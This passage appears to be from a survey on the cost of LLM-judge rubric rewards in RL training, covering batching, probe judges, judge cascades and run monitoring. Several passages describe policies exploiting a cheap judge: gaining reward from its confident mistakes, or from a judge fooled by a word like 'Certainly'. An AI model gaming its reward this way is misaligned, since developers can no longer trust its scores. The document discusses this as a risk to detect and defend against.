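Setup can cost more than everything else. The run uses 32,000 prompts, counting repeats. If the developer uses 4,000 questions eight times each and pays a person $5 to write each reference answer, the references cost $20,000. If every question is new, as in self-play, they cost $160,000. The $5 rate is probably too low, since writing a good answer usually takes longer than judging one. There is no published price for writing references or tests for a run like this.

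Self-play therefore needs a cheaper source of references, such as a program's output or a document. *Rubric-Grounded RL* also suggests having a strong model write the rubrics before training and a cheaper one apply them during it. If each question has eight answers, each scored separately on eight criteria, the strong model then runs once per question instead of 64 times.

### Fewer and smaller judgements

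The simplest way to save money is to put several criteria in one request, so the judge reads the question and answer only once. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) groups up to four criteria this way. When Rao and Callison-Burch gave judges the whole rubric at once, Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash cost about 45% less. DeepSeek's cost fell by only 18%, though a change in how its requests were routed may have reduced the saving. Batching eight criteria saves less than seven eighths of the cost, because the judge still has to reason about each criterion and return a verdict.

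*MatrixReward* (2026) measured how batching criteria into one request affects the trained policy. Its judge compares all 28 pairs of answers in a group of eight. Judging each criterion separately took 112 requests per group and 2.00 billion tokens over the run. Judging all the criteria together took 28 requests per group and 0.52 billion tokens, and the policy's average score fell only from 63.0 to 62.2. Two methods that scored each answer on its own used 0.07 billion tokens, but their policies averaged 56.1 and 57.4. Comparing pairs also takes much more compute as groups grow, since 16 answers make 120 pairs.

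A developer can also skip some criteria. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) borrows a method from exam design. A small network predicts how difficult each criterion is and how well it separates good answers from poor ones. Judging only the half of the criteria predicted to be most informative kept the policy's score within 0.1 points of ordinary GRPO with every criterion judged. In the worked run, that would save about a million judgements. But a criterion that nearly every answer meets, such as avoiding a dangerous dose, carries little information by this measure, and a developer should probably still judge such criteria every time.

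Xie and colleagues' smaller judge reduces the cost of the judging itself. It is a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the internal activations of a 1.7-billion-parameter model without generating text. They trained it on 3,766 GPT-4o verdicts, which cost about $2.43 to collect. At the same price per verdict, using GPT-4o for every judgement in the worked run would cost about $1,300.

The policy trained with the probe scored 0.643 on science rubrics, up from 0.232. The one trained with an 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its verdicts scored 0.594. GPT-4o also graded these answers, so the probe may have had an advantage from learning GPT-4o's preferences. But in a blind comparison, members of the research team preferred the trained policy's answer to the untrained model's on 72 of 100 questions. Larger probes agreed with GPT-4o slightly more often but trained worse policies, possibly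 because they gave too many answers nearly the same score.

### Repeating judgements only where they vary

Asking a judge the same question several times reduces random variation, but three verdicts per criterion would triple the number of judge calls. With yes-or-no verdicts, a developer can ask twice and ask again only if the two disagree. This gives the same result as a majority of three, because a third verdict can't overturn two that agree. In a small check by Rao and Callison-Burch, two runs of Luna gave the same verdict on 71 of 82 judgements. At that rate, the method needs about 2.1 verdicts per criterion on average instead of three.

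Saha and colleagues developed a more general rule for numerical scores, which sends the next request to the answer with the largest $\sigma^2/n$, where $\sigma^2$ is the estimated variance of the judge's scores for that answer and $n$ is the number of scores so far. They tested it on 1,000 answers and measured the largest error in any answer's average score. They conclude that the rule halves the number of requests needed, but in their results 50,000 adaptive requests did at least as well as 100,000 evenly spread ones in only four of eight comparisons, and somewhat worse in the other four.

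This saving doesn't carry over easily to training. The method used about 20 requests per answer just to estimate the variances, and a training run usually judges each answer once. Giving all 256,000 answers 20 overall scores would take 5.1 million requests, more than twice as many as the whole worked run. The method makes more sense for scoring a small test set at each checkpoint.

Repeating a judgment also can't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time. In the *Autorubric* experiments, Rao and Callison-Burch combined three or five verdicts from the same model on a set of chatbot answers. This raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy by at most 1.1 points and lowered GPT-5.4-nano's by 2.0 to 4.1 points. They ran each version once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

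### Choosing among judges by cost and noise

When several judges are available, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget*, show that the best choice for each answer $k$ is the judge $j$ with the smallest

$$c_j\,\sigma_{k,j}^2,$$

its price times the variance of its scores on that answer. Suppose one judge costs $0.001 with a variance of 0.20, and another costs $0.01 with a variance of 0.05. One cent buys ten scores from the cheap judge, whose average has a variance of 0.02, or one score from the expensive judge, with a variance of 0.05. The cheap judge is the better buy, although each of its scores is less reliable.

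The proof assumes that every judge is right on average, but this assumption fails when a policy exploits a judge. A judge that always accepts answers containing "Certainly" has zero variance on them, so the rule would choose it every time. Lee and colleagues gave all three judges the same price in the test on real judge scores, so only their simulations show what happens when prices differ.

### A cheap judge that passes on its doubts

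In a *cascade*, a cheap judge scores every case, and a better judge scores only those the cheap judge scored with low confidence. If $d$ is the share passed on, a judgement costs $c_{\text{cheap}} + d\,c_{\text{better}}$ on average. In the worked run, using Jev first and passing 30% of cases to Gemini 3.8 Flash would cost about $2,500, compared with $8,400 for Gemini alone.

Rao and Callison-Burch tested such cascades on nine sets of judgements. On seven, a cascade that started with Jev could match the best language-model judge for less than half its cost. On HealthBench, it cost 15.6% as much as Gemini. On essays by English learners, it cost 99.8% as much, because Jev's confidence there did not predict whether it was right. The language models were cheaper when they read whole rubrics, and the cascade then cost less than half as much on only four sets.

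The cascades added little accuracy. When the second judge was one of the cheaper language models, no cascade that started with Jev beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points, even with the confidence threshold chosen on the test data. When Jev was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. Using more expensive models as the second judge didn't solve this.

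Training could make this weakness worse than it was in these tests, which used fixed answers. A policy gains the most reward from the cheap judge's confident mistakes, and the cascade never sends those to the better judge. A developer can also send the better judge a random share of the confident verdicts. Checking 2% of them with Gemini 3.8 Flash would cost less than $170.

### When a cheap judge spoils the run

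The price of judging doesn't include the cost of a run that is spoiled because the policy learns to exploit the judge. No published study estimates that cost, but a developer can. If everything except judging costs $20,000, a spoiled run with Luna wastes $20,750, and replacing Luna with Terra adds about $5,250. Terra may be harder to exploit, and it recovers its extra cost if it lowers the chance of a spoiled run by at least about 25 percentage points. If everything except judging costs $200,000, a reduction of 2.6 points is enough.

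A strong judge can instead monitor the run while a cheap one supplies the rewards. Scoring 300 test answers every 25 steps takes 48,000 judgements, or about $600 at Gemini 3.1 Pro's price. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with a weak judge, the policy peaked around step 250. If the run in the worked example peaked there too, continuing to the end would waste half of the $20,000. Noticing the decline and stopping by step 300 would reduce the waste to $2,000, if the strong judge could detect the fault and the developer had saved the earlier checkpoint.

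Training can also waste money without reward hacking. In the $12 *Autorubric* run, the policy's score on separate prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795 by step 25, then fell to 0.629 by step 45, so roughly half of the judging budget was spent on steps that made the policy worse. This doesn't look like reward hacking, because the training judge's scores fell too. The early gain is also uncertain, because when a different model judged new answers from the starting model and the step-25 checkpoint, the improvement was only 0.023 and could have been chance.
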